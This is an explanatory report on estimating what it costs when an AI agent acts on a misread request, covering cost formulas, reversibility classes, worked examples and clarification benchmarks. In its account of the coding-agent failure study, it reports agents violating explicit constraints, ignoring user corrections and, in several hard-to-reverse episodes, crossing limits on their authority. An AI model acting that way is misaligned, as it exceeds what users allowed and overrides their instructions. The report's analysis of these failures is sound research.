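# Estimating the cost of an agent acting on a misread user request

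## What a misread request costs and how the parts add up

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a request by taking actions as well as answering. With the right access, it can book a flight to Lisbon instead of just describing the options as a chatbot would. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), there is no consensus on a definition, but agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal the user sets.

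The model in an agent doesn't act on the outside world directly. *How tool use works*, documentation from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that the model produces a structured request naming an operation and its inputs. Ordinary software runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation, where the model can request another. Each such action is a tool call. Anthropic's examples of calls with side effects are sending an email, writing a file and updating a record. When a call has side effects, a mistake can do more than waste a moment of reading time. The software that runs the call can check that an email address is well formed, but not that it belongs to the person the user had in mind.

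### Misreading, botching and disobeying

Most requests leave something open, so the agent has to choose a reading, or interpretation, of what the user asked for. A misreading occurs when the agent acts on a reading the user did not intend. An agent that understands the task but does it badly, or that breaks a clear instruction, has failed in a different way, though these failures can look similar to a misreading.

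Records of real work contain all three. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between software developers and coding agents and extracted 16,118 episodes in which the developer visibly pushed back. In one, a developer asked "could we paginate?" and the agent built infinite scroll, where new items load as the reader moves down the page. In the next message, the developer asked how to get to the next page. In another episode, a user asked why slide 2 was showing in landscape. The agent took the question for a complaint and changed the shape of the slides, but the user wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

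In a faulty implementation, the agent understands the task but does it incorrectly. One agent, asked for more tests, wrote a test that expected the year 1961 from a function that returned 1936. In other cases the agent violates an explicit constraint. One developer asked for a minimal database change, to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. Tang and colleagues labelled 26.95% of episodes as misread intent, 38.33% as violations of an explicit constraint and 17.82% as faulty implementation. An episode could carry several labels (the slide case counts both as a misreading and as overreach), so the categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest. In 44.10% of the misread episodes, the developer had left a consequential gap in the request and the agent had filled it with something plausible.

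In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used similar distinctions to classify 170 failed agent runs, but gave each run a single root cause. Misinterpreting the user's goal accounted for 15.4% of the failed runs on retail customer-service tasks, 9.1% on one set of open-ended web and file tasks, and none on cloud-computing incidents. Runs that failed because the agent lacked information it needed from the user had a separate category. Three annotators independently labelled 30 of the runs, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement), so trained people can apply such distinctions consistently.

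The distinction matters for cost because the three failures come to light in different ways. A malformed command tends to produce an error message. Among episodes with a known outcome in Tang and colleagues' logs, agents corrected 20.21% of malformed commands and similar slips themselves, compared with 2.99% of all failures. A broken constraint is visible to anyone who compares the instruction with the result. A misreading can produce competent work that passes every test, and often only the user knows that it answers the wrong request. The logs also exclude misreadings that the developer fixed without saying so or never noticed, and unnoticed errors are the most likely to remain until they can no longer be undone.

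### The right reading as the baseline

The error cost, C, is the expected loss when the agent acts on a misread request, compared with acting on the right reading. C is larger than the visible damage because it also includes the benefit the user would have gotten from the job they meant.

Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, give a short proof that shows why. Their subject is voice agents, and one of their examples is an agent that hears "fifteen" as "fifty" and sends a parcel to the wrong address. Let p be the probability that the agent has understood correctly, G the gain from the right action, D the harm from the wrong one, and κ the effort that a question costs the user. Acting at once is worth pG − (1 − p)D on average. Asking first is worth G − κ, provided the answer settles the matter. Subtract one from the other, and acting is at least as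 good as asking exactly when

(1 − p)(G + D) ≤ κ.

The expected cost of a misreading is the chance of error times C, where C = G + D, the harm done plus the gain forgone. Suppose a parcel meant for number fifteen goes to the wrong address. If the misdelivery does $200 of harm and the correct delivery would have been worth $50, C is $250. If asking a question takes $5 worth of the user's time, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a misreading is above 2%. Counting only the harm would raise that threshold to 2.5%.

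Estimating C helps an agent decide whether to ask the user a question, which is worthwhile when the probability of a misreading times the error cost exceeds the cost of the question. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, reach the same rule for agents that can hand a decision over to a human. They set the cost of a correct action at zero, so their error cost is also measured relative to the right result. If a mistake costs four times as much as a handover, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% sure. *Value of Information* (2026), a framework for communication between people and agents, generalizes the rule by subtracting the cost of asking a question from the question's value. This is useful because answers can be vague. If a question would prevent only 80% of misreadings, asking is worthwhile only when 0.8 times the probability of a misreading times the error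 cost exceeds the cost of the question.

Probability and error cost are separate inputs to this rule, and knowing one reveals little about the other. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes two agents that may be equally likely to fail, but one is about to open the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, and the other is about to email the wrong recipient, which may not be. A confidence score alone would not distinguish them. People seem to take some account of the difference. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) found that participants were somewhat more willing to ask for clarification when a mistake meant breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer than when it meant opening the wrong cabinet. They explain this pattern through expected regret, the average shortfall from the best choice under full information.

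The word "given" in the definition of C means that C assumes the misreading has already happened. If a request has several possible wrong readings, C is the average of their losses, weighted by how likely each is given that the request was misread. A misreading can therefore be rare and have an enormous error cost, or be common and have almost none.

### What existing lists of factors contain

Governance bodies have mostly approached the size of the loss through lists of factors. The best known for agents is in Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025), written by people from companies, universities and civil society. The report bases an agent's need for automated monitoring that can halt it mid-task on stakes, reversibility and affordances (what the agent's design enables it to do).

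| Factor | Examples that call for more monitoring | Examples that call for less |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Access to sensitive personal and financial data; communications that can trigger legal liability; regulated high-risk domains; health and safety; changes to critical code | Writing bios, resumes and websites; scheduling; summarising |
| Reversibility | Financial transactions; deleting or overwriting data; sending communications | Work in a sandbox (an isolated test environment); third-party services that allow reversal under conditions |
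| Affordances | Choosing and chaining tools freely; memory that persists across sessions; extended planning | Predefined tools and workflows; memory limited to single episodes |

Two of the factors describe the loss itself. Affordances relate both to how often things go wrong and to how far the effects spread, because Partnership on AI is concerned that a less constrained agent is more likely to fail in subtle or cascading ways.

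IMDA separates these more carefully, treating risk as a function of likelihood and impact and listing factors for each. The impact factors are the domain's tolerance for error, access to sensitive data, access to external systems, the scope of the agent's actions (whether it can only read a database or also write to it) and reversibility. The likelihood factors include the agent's autonomy and the complexity of the task. Access to external systems is on both lists, which is reasonable because an outside connection exposes the agent to manipulation and also lets its errors affect other systems. IMDA also names misinterpretation of the user's intent as a source of risk, and distinguishes erroneous actions from unauthorised ones.

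Lists like these classify tasks by kind, which is a rough guide to how serious a particular error would be. Partnership on AI treats scheduling as low-stakes. IMDA gives an appointment on the wrong date as an example of an erroneous action, and adds that a wrong medical appointment may affect a patient's health. Both are right about the cases they have in mind, but "scheduling" covers both a team lunch and a biopsy.

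The lists also leave out time as a quantity. Partnership on AI wants failures detected early, but its factors don't include how long the user will take to notice one. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, show that what happens after the act can affect whether asking first is worthwhile. Earlier work on clarifying questions generally assumed that the exchange ends once the assistant has answered. Their assistant also considers that the user may correct it. It values acting as the immediate reward, plus the expected reward of acting again once the user has responded, minus the cost to the user of responding. On ambiguous questions where the user could easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant often concluded that asking first had no advantage over answering and waiting for the correction. The error cost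 should therefore include how long the user takes to notice a mistake and how hard it is to repair.

### The formula, term by term

The pieces fit together as follows:

**C = h₀ + r·E[min(T, H)] + P(T ≤ W)·K + P(T > W)·L**

This formula was put together for this report from familiar parts. None of the works named above combines them in this form. E[ ] stands for an average over everything uncertain, and P( ) for a probability.

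**h₀** is the harm that occurs immediately and cannot be undone. Finding it requires looking at the consequences of a command as well as the command itself. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that reverting a local file does not retract a published release, and cancelling a tool call does not remove data that someone has copied. Similarly, if the wrong person has read a salary figure in a message, deleting the message does not make them forget it.

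**r·E[min(T, H)]** is the expected harm that builds up until the user notices the error or it stops mattering, whichever comes first. T is the noticing time, from the wrong action until the user recognises it as wrong, and r is the harm per hour over that time. H is the time after which the error no longer matters. Without this cut-off, errors that are never noticed would count as infinitely harmful.

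For example, a shop owner tells an agent to put the lamps on sale for a day, meaning the desk lamps, and the agent discounts the floor lamps. Suppose the mistake loses $40 an hour and the sale ends after 24 hours. Suppose also that the time to notice it averages 10 hours and follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of noticing in the next minute is the same however long the error has stood. The error then lasts min(T, H) hours, which averages 10 × (1 − e^(−24/10)), or about 9.1 hours, and the running harm averages about $364.

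**P(T ≤ W)·K** covers errors that the user notices within the undo window W, the time during which an undo still works. K is the repair cost, the time and money needed to undo the wrong action and do the right one. K is rarely zero, even when the undo is a single click, because someone still has to work out what went wrong and make the request again.

**P(T > W)·L** covers errors that the user notices too late or never, where L is the lasting loss. The two probabilities add up to one, so every misreading adds either K or L to the total from the first two terms.

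Each loss should go into only one term. Harm that would remain after an immediate, successful undo goes into h₀. Harm that grows with each hour of delay goes into r, and harm that the undo would have prevented altogether goes into L. Putting the leaked salary figure into both h₀ and L would count it twice.

A handful of severe cases can account for much of an expected cost, so a typical loss is a poor estimate of C. In the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, 90.50% led only to lost effort or trust for the developer, 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 0.07%, or 11 episodes, did damage that was hard to reverse. Nearly all of these losses look like K. But if each of those 11 caused a thousand times the loss of an ordinary correction, together they would make up about two fifths of the total. The figures do not measure misreadings specifically, because they cover every kind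 of failure and most of the 11 involved agents crossing explicit limits on their authority. The severity labels are also unreliable, since the language model that assigned them matched the human experts on 64% of a test sample.

Blast radius means the people, records and systems that one wrong action can affect. The estimate accounts for it by summing each term over all of them, so it has no symbol of its own. A message that reaches forty wrong people has forty values of h₀ and forty of L, which can differ because one recipient may be a colleague and another a competitor. Expected losses can be added even when the losses are linked, so the sum remains correct if a single complaint alerts the user to all forty at once. However, a shared cost, such as that of one command that restores a thousand records, is counted only once.

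The formula assumes that an undo works completely until W and then not at all, although many real undos lose effectiveness gradually. It also assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate and that the user acts as soon as they notice the mistake. If the undo takes five minutes to carry out, the effective window is five minutes shorter. These assumptions aren't hard to refine, but doing so is seldom worthwhile, because the uncertainty about T and L is usually much larger than the error from assuming steady harm or a sudden cutoff.

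### Two people called Sam

A user tells an agent, "send the figures to Sam." The address book contains two Sams, one on the user's finance team and one who works for a client. The user means the colleague, but the agent picks the client's employee. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose the mail program holds each outgoing message for 30 seconds, during which the user can cancel it. No message is sent in that time, so h₀ = 0, and the colleague is in no hurry, so r = 0. Cancelling the message and sending it to the right Sam takes a few minutes of attention, so K = $3. If the client gets the figures, the damage to the negotiation is L = $2,000.

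If the agent sends the message at once, the client receives the figures unless the user notices within the 30 seconds. If the time to notice is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 minutes, the probability of noticing within half a minute is 1 − e^(−0.5/10), or 4.9%, so the client receives the figures 95.1% of the time.

Now suppose the agent writes the same message to the same wrong Sam but leaves it as a draft for the user to check and send. The window for catching the mistake now has no time limit and closes only when the user sends the message. Assume the user catches the wrong name 95% of the time.

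| | Sent at once | Draft for the user to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching the error in time | 4.9% | 95% |
| Repair part, P(T ≤ W)·K | $0.15 | $2.85 |
| Lasting part, P(T > W)·L | $1,902.46 | $100.00 |
| Error cost C | about $1,903 | about $103 |

The misreading, K and L are the same in both columns. The difference of about $1,800 comes entirely from the chance of catching the error early enough to help. Nearly all of the remaining cost in the second column comes from the 5% of cases in which the user looks at the draft and misses the name. Making the repair free would save $2.85 in the second column and $0.15 in the first.

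Under the exponential assumption, the chance of a timely catch depends only on the ratio of the window to the mean noticing time. For immediate sending to match the draft's 95%, the window would have to grow from 30 seconds to about 30 minutes, or the mean noticing time would have to fall from 10 minutes to about 10 seconds. Doubling the window to one minute raises the chance of a catch only to 9.5% and still leaves C at about $1,810.

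Whether the agent should ask first can depend on whether it would otherwise send the message or only draft it. If the chance of picking the wrong Sam is 2% and a question costs $5, sending at once carries an expected loss of about $38 per request, so the agent should ask. With a draft, the expected loss is about $2, so a question costs more than it could save. But the user has to check every draft, including the 98% that already name the right Sam. C excludes that effort because it counts only what happens after a misreading, but the comparison should include it. On these figures, a draft beats a question only if checking it costs the user less than about $3 per message, which is the $5 cost of a question minus the $2 expected loss with a draft.

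The draft's advantage depends on how reliably the user checks it. If the user is busy and catches the wrong name 80% of the time instead of 95%, C for the draft rises from about $103 to about $402.

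## What is at stake in the wrong reading

The stakes of a misreading are how much worse the outcome is when the agent acts on the wrong reading instead of the right one, before any repair. The standard way to calculate them is with a table that has a row for each thing the user might have meant and a column for each action the agent could take. Each cell holds the value of one action under one reading. The stakes are the value of the best action in the row for what the user really meant, minus the value of the action the agent took in that same row. This difference is called the regret of the action.

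### Acting or not acting

Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), used a table of this kind for LookOut, a Microsoft program that worked alongside a user's email. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something after reading a message, and could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment. The user either has the goal (G) or doesn't, and the program either acts (A) or doesn't, which gives four outcomes. Horvitz gave each a utility between 0 and 1. The values below are invented.

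| | Open the calendar | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to schedule | u(A,G) = 1.0 | u(¬A,G) = 0.5 |
| User is only reading | u(A,¬G) = 0.7 | u(¬A,¬G) = 0.9 |

Failing to help costs 0.5 and interrupting costs 0.2. Acting becomes the better choice once the probability of the goal passes the point where the two columns have the same expected utility:

p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

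Here the threshold is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. The utilities depend on the circumstances. Horvitz noted that an unwanted window is worse when the user is concentrating on something else. If u(A,¬G) drops to 0.4 as a result, the threshold rises to 50%. A user in a hurry loses more when help fails to appear, which lowers the threshold. Horvitz also added a column for asking the user. Asking is usually better than a wrong action but worse than a right one, so there are two thresholds, and the program should ask between them.

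Only differences within a row affect the threshold. Adding 0.3 to both cells of the top row would not change it, because the agent would get the extra 0.3 whichever action it chose.

### When an ambiguity costs nothing

A user asks an agent to order Friday lunch for the team. "The team" could mean the five designers, or eight people if it includes the contractors. A small tray feeds six and costs $60, and a large one feeds ten and usually costs $90. If the agent orders the small tray and eight people turn up, a last-minute second order costs another $100.

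| Who "the team" is | Small tray | Large tray, usual price | Large tray, on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five designers | $60 | $90 | $55 |
| Eight, with contractors | $160 | $90 | $55 |

On an ordinary day, ordering the large tray wastes $30 if only the designers come, and ordering the small tray wastes $70 if the contractors come too. When the large tray is on sale, it is the cheapest choice in both rows. The request is still ambiguous, but the agent has no reason to ask because no answer from the user would change the order.

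On the ordinary day, the value of an answer depends on the probability q that the contractors are coming. The expected regret is 70q dollars for the small tray and 30(1 − q) dollars for the large one. An agent that cannot ask should pick the tray with the lower expected regret, and that regret is the most a perfect answer could save. It peaks at $21, when q is 30%.

Researchers studying clarifying questions sometimes exclude harmless ambiguities. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) tested when household robots should ask about an instruction, but left out ambiguities between interchangeable pieces of tableware because a sensible assistant would pick one and act.

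### Pricing the missing facts

Few real tasks fit in a table with two rows and two columns. A dispatcher planning a morning's deliveries has too many possible routes to fill in such a table by hand. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by using tasks that optimization software can solve. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks in routing, scheduling, staffing and other areas. The agent gets a short request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows the missing facts but answers only questions about a specific object, so the agent learns nothing by asking "any other constraints?"

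Some of these facts, such as whether a truck broke down that morning, have little to do with how the agent reads the request. But the calculation is the same as for an ambiguous request, because the agent has to commit to one plan without knowing which of two problems it faces.

A plan's loss is 0 if it is optimal. Otherwise, the loss is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the optimum, up to a maximum of 1. A plan that nobody could carry out gets a loss of 1. The value of a hidden fact h is its minimax regret:

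Δ(h) = min over plans x of max{loss of x without h, loss of x with h}

Minimax regret is the worse of a plan's two losses, for the plan where that worse loss is smallest. A regret of zero means that a single plan is optimal whether or not the fact holds. For lunch on an ordinary day, the minimax regret is $30, because the large tray never wastes more than that. An agent that confidently misreads the request orders for five instead of hedging, and wastes $70. The error cost C of a confident misreading can therefore be much larger than the minimax regret, which is the smallest worst-case loss available to an agent that knows it is missing something.

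One task is to blend candy for the highest profit, which today is $2,800. It would have been $3,250 at the glucose-syrup price in the records and $5,110 at the recorded maltose price. The best blend is the same at either glucose-syrup price, so the agent can't avoid losing the $450, and that price has a regret of zero once the agent knows the other facts. The maltose price does change the best blend, but its regret is only 0.093 because most of the $2,310 loss is also unavoidable. A blend chosen to be safe at either maltose price would give up at most about $260 of today's profit.

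How much a fact matters also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task about shared rides, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, but the records list 11:40. That fact has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other facts. For a 25-minute limit on each ride, the regret instead rises from 0 to 0.141. Estimating the stakes of each ambiguity in a request separately can therefore overstate them or miss them.

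The same task includes a note that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40. It sounds as important as the note about vehicle 1, but the same plan is optimal with or without it. Tang, Fan and colleagues call such facts twins. They included 95 twins among the 235 hidden facts to test whether agents could tell which facts mattered.

| Model | Initial loss, facts hidden | Initial loss, facts given | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
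|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

With the facts hidden, 58% to 98% of initial plans were unworkable, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 28% when the agent had every fact from the start. The models could mostly solve the problems when they had the facts, but they did not find out what they needed to know. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything. The other three were poor at recognising which missing facts mattered. They learned relevant facts only slightly more often than the irrelevant twins, and on 17 of the larger tasks they showed no such preference. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions each and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

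The operator in those runs was a language model that Tang, Fan and colleagues had calibrated on people. They first had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks. After a wrong plan, 43% of the human replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it, often saying only that the plan was wrong, compared with 7% of replies from an uncalibrated simulated user. The participants weren't experts in the tasks, but they had the facts in front of them and could see a check of each plan, so ignorance doesn't explain the omissions. A user's objection may therefore not make clear what they meant, and the agent's second attempt can also go wrong. The effect on the final result was modest in this study, with 7.6% of plans still unworkable after revisions with human operators and 6.1% with the uncalibrated simulation.

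Ask2Decide's scale measures loss within a task and is of little use for comparing stakes across tasks. Any unworkable plan gets a loss of 1, whether it leaves a candy order unfilled or a hospital ward without a nurse. Likewise, a 10% shortfall counts the same for a small shop as for an airline. To put these losses into C, someone would have to convert them into money or another common unit.

### Stakes chosen by the researcher

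In its experiments, *Value of Information* compares unlike tasks directly by assigning a stake to each. In one task, the agent plays 20 Questions to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess is worth 1. In the other, it questions a patient to identify one of 15 conditions, and a correct diagnosis is worth 10. A wrong answer earns nothing in either.

Those two numbers largely determine how long the agent keeps asking. A question that costs 0.05 is worth asking in the animal game only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points, while in the diagnosis the threshold is half a point.

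In a published example, the agent stopped the animal game after eight questions and correctly answered alpaca, though it was only 55% confident. In the medical case, a rival method that stopped at 90% confidence wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions. The agent using the framework continued to question 13 and correctly diagnosed constipation. Early in that conversation, it had valued a question at 0.34. If a diagnosis had been worth 1, the same question would have been worth 0.034, less than the penalty for asking it, and the agent would have committed to a wrong diagnosis after one or two questions.

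The averages show a similar pattern for one of the two models tested. When the penalty for each question rose from 0.01 to 0.05, Gemini 2.5 Flash cut its questions about animals from 8.5 to 4.2 per game, but its medical questions only from 7.6 to 7.0. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour in either task.

Nothing in the conversations shows that a diagnosis matters ten times as much as an alpaca. At a ratio of 1,000, an improvement of 0.005 percentage points would justify another question, and the agent would rarely have reason to stop before running out of turns. The scoring also treats a wrong diagnosis as no worse than none, so it counts the lost benefit but not the harm. If a wrong diagnosis did 40 units of harm, the stakes would be 50, and the improvement needed from each question would fall to 0.1 percentage points.

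### Where real figures could come from

Derner gives a fuller table for robots that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. Its entries are losses, so lower is better.

| Instruction | Carry out | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Impossible | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Derner writes that the values "state a preference rather than an estimate", and leaves the robot's operator to set them. He has not yet tried to obtain them from real operators. The table gives every ambiguous instruction the same loss of 5, so fetching the wrong mug counts the same as fitting the wrong bolt.

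A rough figure for the loss from an unsafe action is good enough when the agent is nearly certain whether an instruction is clear or unsafe. With a loss of 20, a robot choosing between "clear" and "unsafe" should act only when it is about 95% sure that the instruction is clear. The threshold is 75% at a loss of 5 and 99% at a loss of 100. Yet when Derner varied this loss from 5 to 100, the average loss per instruction in two unfamiliar robot settings stayed between 0.050 and 0.091. This is probably because the instructions there were easy to classify, so few probabilities fell between the thresholds.

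Businesses have faced the same problem for longer. Ng and Imbens (2026), in *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach*, describe how Amazon could weigh gains on one measure against losses on another when it tests changes to its supply chain. They discuss three ways to get the weights:

- A manager can state them, but other managers may disagree.
- Analysts can look for weights that would justify the company's past decisions. Sometimes no weights fit them all, and if the past decisions were bad, the weights carry the mistakes forward.
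- A statistical model can predict the effect on revenue, though its accuracy is often impossible to check.

All three have counterparts for agents. A user can state what a mistake would cost, as in the assistant built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, whose user-configurable cost function includes the cost of receiving the wrong action. Past behaviour is also informative, since someone who rereads every email to clients but none to colleagues shows which mistakes worry them. Records of refunds, rework hours and complaints can be used to predict costs. They are probably the best source for common commercial errors, like a parcel sent to the wrong address, and the weakest for rare and severe ones, which leave few records.

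### Losses that resist a price

Some losses have no obvious figure. Part of the damage to trust can be estimated from the time a user spends checking the work of an agent they no longer trust. The lost trust of a client who received someone else's file is harder to value, and so is harm to privacy or health.

An exact price is often unnecessary. Ng and Imbens did not know what a better customer experience was worth to Amazon, so they tried a range of values and looked for where the decision changed. In another experiment, the new policy made both measures worse, so no reasonable weighting could have justified launching it. The same approach works for a single request. Suppose an agent is about to send a medical test result, there is a 1% chance that it has picked the wrong recipient, and asking costs $2 of the user's time. Asking is worthwhile if the disclosure would do more than $200 of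 harm, so the decision doesn't require an exact value for the patient's privacy.

A fixed limit is another option. Derner tested a rule that stopped the robot from acting whenever the probability of an unsafe instruction passed a set level, whatever the expected losses. It raised the average loss on his calibration data only from 0.251 to 0.252. But a limit still involves valuation because, as Horvitz observed, a threshold that someone sets by hand implies a set of utilities. A user who tells an agent to act only when it is 95% sure treats a wrong action as 19 times as bad as a failure to act. Many people would find the limit easier to state than the ratio, but working out the ratio is worthwhile because it lets them check whether they agree with it.

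### Losses to other people, and who sets the figures

All four of Horvitz's utilities measure value to the user. That was reasonable for a program that opened a calendar on the user's screen, but an agent that places orders or sends messages can also harm other people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this an externality of action and sums the expected harm over every party the action affects. For example, if an agent orders the wrong safety equipment, the buyer loses money but workers bear the physical risk. A table that includes only the buyer's losses would make C too small.

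The people affected may also have no way to object. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service, slowing it down for other users. The company cannot identify the account responsible. *When Agents Act Unwatched* found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but those people were rarely notified or given a way to challenge the action.

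Who should set the figures depends partly on who bears the losses. LookOut came with default utilities that users could change, which suits losses that fall on the user. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) contrasts agents that copy their user's attitude to risk with agents whose developers set or tightly constrain it. The case for copying is strongest when users risk only what is theirs. An agent that copies a careless user will be careless with other people's interests too, and giving users more control does not solve this. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of agents that operate a user's accounts on online platforms, finds that user control generally leaves too little incentive to reduce risks to third parties unless liability rules, certification or compensating payments provide the missing incentive.

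*We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) calls for developers, users, policymakers and ethicists to settle such trade-offs together. A workable division is for users to set the figures for their own losses, and for developers and regulators to set minimums for everyone else's, which users could raise but not lower. Someone who is relaxed about misfiled holiday photos could set a low figure for those, but not for a patient's test results. This requires the figures to be visible. *Ethics2vec* (2025) assumes that every automatic agent weighs different kinds of loss against each other, at least implicitly, and points out that its user typically doesn't know the weights.

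## What can be undone and at what price

Stakes measure the damage before anyone repairs it. A repair can remove more of that damage for some actions than for others. Suppose an agent misreads four requests and moves the wrong folder, books the wrong train, removes the wrong colleague's access to a system and emails the wrong customer. It can move the folder back. It can cancel the train booking, but the user pays a fee. Restoring the colleague's access may take an administrator who is away until Monday. The agent can't undo the email once the customer has read it.

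Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes along these lines.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that leads to a state the user accepts as equivalent | Ask, or stay within a budget the user approved |
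| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort. Changes to access rights, passwords, running services and physical objects also belong here | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery exists, as with disclosed information or data destroyed without a copy | Never act alone |

Exact restoration, the R1 class, has three conditions:

- Someone or something recorded the earlier state in full.
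- The actor can already write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Meeting one condition is not enough. Suppose an agent cuts the price of the wrong product from $90 to $60. The shop's log records the old price, which meets the first condition. But the agent may lack permission to raise prices, and customers may already have bought at $60. Refunding or honouring those orders would be compensation, because it would leave the shop in an acceptable state that differs from the original one.

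Each class assumes that the call works as requested. That suits misreadings, where the tool usually does what the agent asked. If a call has several effects, the most serious one sets its class, and an unclassified call counts as R4. An operator can lower a call's class by arranging a safeguard, such as saving a copy of a file before each edit, unless the call discloses information.

The boundary between delivering content and triggering a notification remains unclear. Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. When a change triggers a notification, they ignore the notification and classify the change. Moving the wrong meeting could therefore count as restorable even though forty people received an email about it and some rearranged their day.

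The class also doesn't measure the size of the loss. Telling a supplier the wrong colour for a logo is strictly irreversible but may cost nothing, while a compensable purchase can have a ruinous cancellation fee. Waghmare and Sufi intend the classes to supplement judgments of severity, and estimating C requires both.

### A shorter scale and a single ratio

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. (Programmers usually use the word more broadly, for any action that has no further effect when repeated.) Reversible actions have an exact inverse, compensable ones have an acceptable remedy, and irreversible ones have neither. The scheme descends from sagas, which database researchers proposed in 1987 for handling long transactions. A saga splits a transaction into steps and pairs each step with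 another that compensates for it if the transaction has to be abandoned.

The two scales mostly match, but Zhai and colleagues have no separate class for recovery that depends on another person. They also treat a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi would put an email to an outsider in R4. The better choice depends on the message, because a correction repairs most of the damage from a wrong meeting time but does little about a leaked salary.

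Zhai and colleagues summarise a task's flexibility in a reversibility ratio:

ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all tools available for the task

An agent with nine tools for reading records and one for making payments has a ratio ρ of 0.9, even if every task ends in a payment. The ratio reflects only which tools are available, not how often the agent uses them or what is at stake. Zhai and colleagues use it to derive a minimum number of actions with unavoidable costs, (1 − ρ) times the number of steps, but this minimum holds only if the agent calls its tools about equally often.

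Waghmare and Sufi's registry of 536 tools shows that the share of idempotent and reversible tools can overstate how much can be undone. They rate 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. If R0 and R1 count as the idempotent and reversible classes, that share is 0.68. But R0 tools change nothing, and of the 203 tools that do change something, only 31 (15%) are restorable and more than half are irreversible.

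*Revisable by Design* makes the stronger claim that a better model can't remove these costs. Once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user wants, somebody has to bear the cost of compensating for it. The remedy is to change the tools or the order of work, for instance by adding a cancellation function or leaving irreversible steps until last.

Zhai and colleagues tested how an agent should respond when a correction arrives partway through a task. Their benchmark has three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report. Each correction contradicted a compensable action the agent had already taken. The corrections represented users changing their minds, but an agent that learns it has misread a request is in the same position. The main test had 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, and a language model graded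 the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the correction | Quality | Finished actions discarded | Tokens used (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed: agent had the right request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77.1 |
| Undo from the first conflict and replan | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136.8 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116.6 |
| Carry on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 137.0 |
| Ignore the correction | 1.99 | 0 | 110.0 |

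Undoing only the actions from the first conflict onward kept nearly all the finished work and produced results about as good as a restart. It saved actions but not computing, because it used more tokens (the units of text a model processes).

The first row, where the agent had the correct request from the start, is the right baseline for the error cost. Compared with that baseline, even a careful repair left quality 0.72 points lower and the run used 77% more tokens. The tools were simulated, so these figures leave out real cancellation fees and annoyed recipients.

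### Later work and incomplete undos

Waghmare and Sufi also used small test files and databases to check whether particular undos work. In one experiment, the test software saved a copy of a text file, and then an agent edited the file. In some cases another edit followed. The researchers then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit, on four versions of the file.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Three-way merge |
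|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored, 4 of 4 | Original restored, 4 of 4 | Original restored, 4 of 4 |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Later work erased, 4 of 4 | File left alone, 4 of 4 | Agent's edit removed and later work kept, 4 of 4 |
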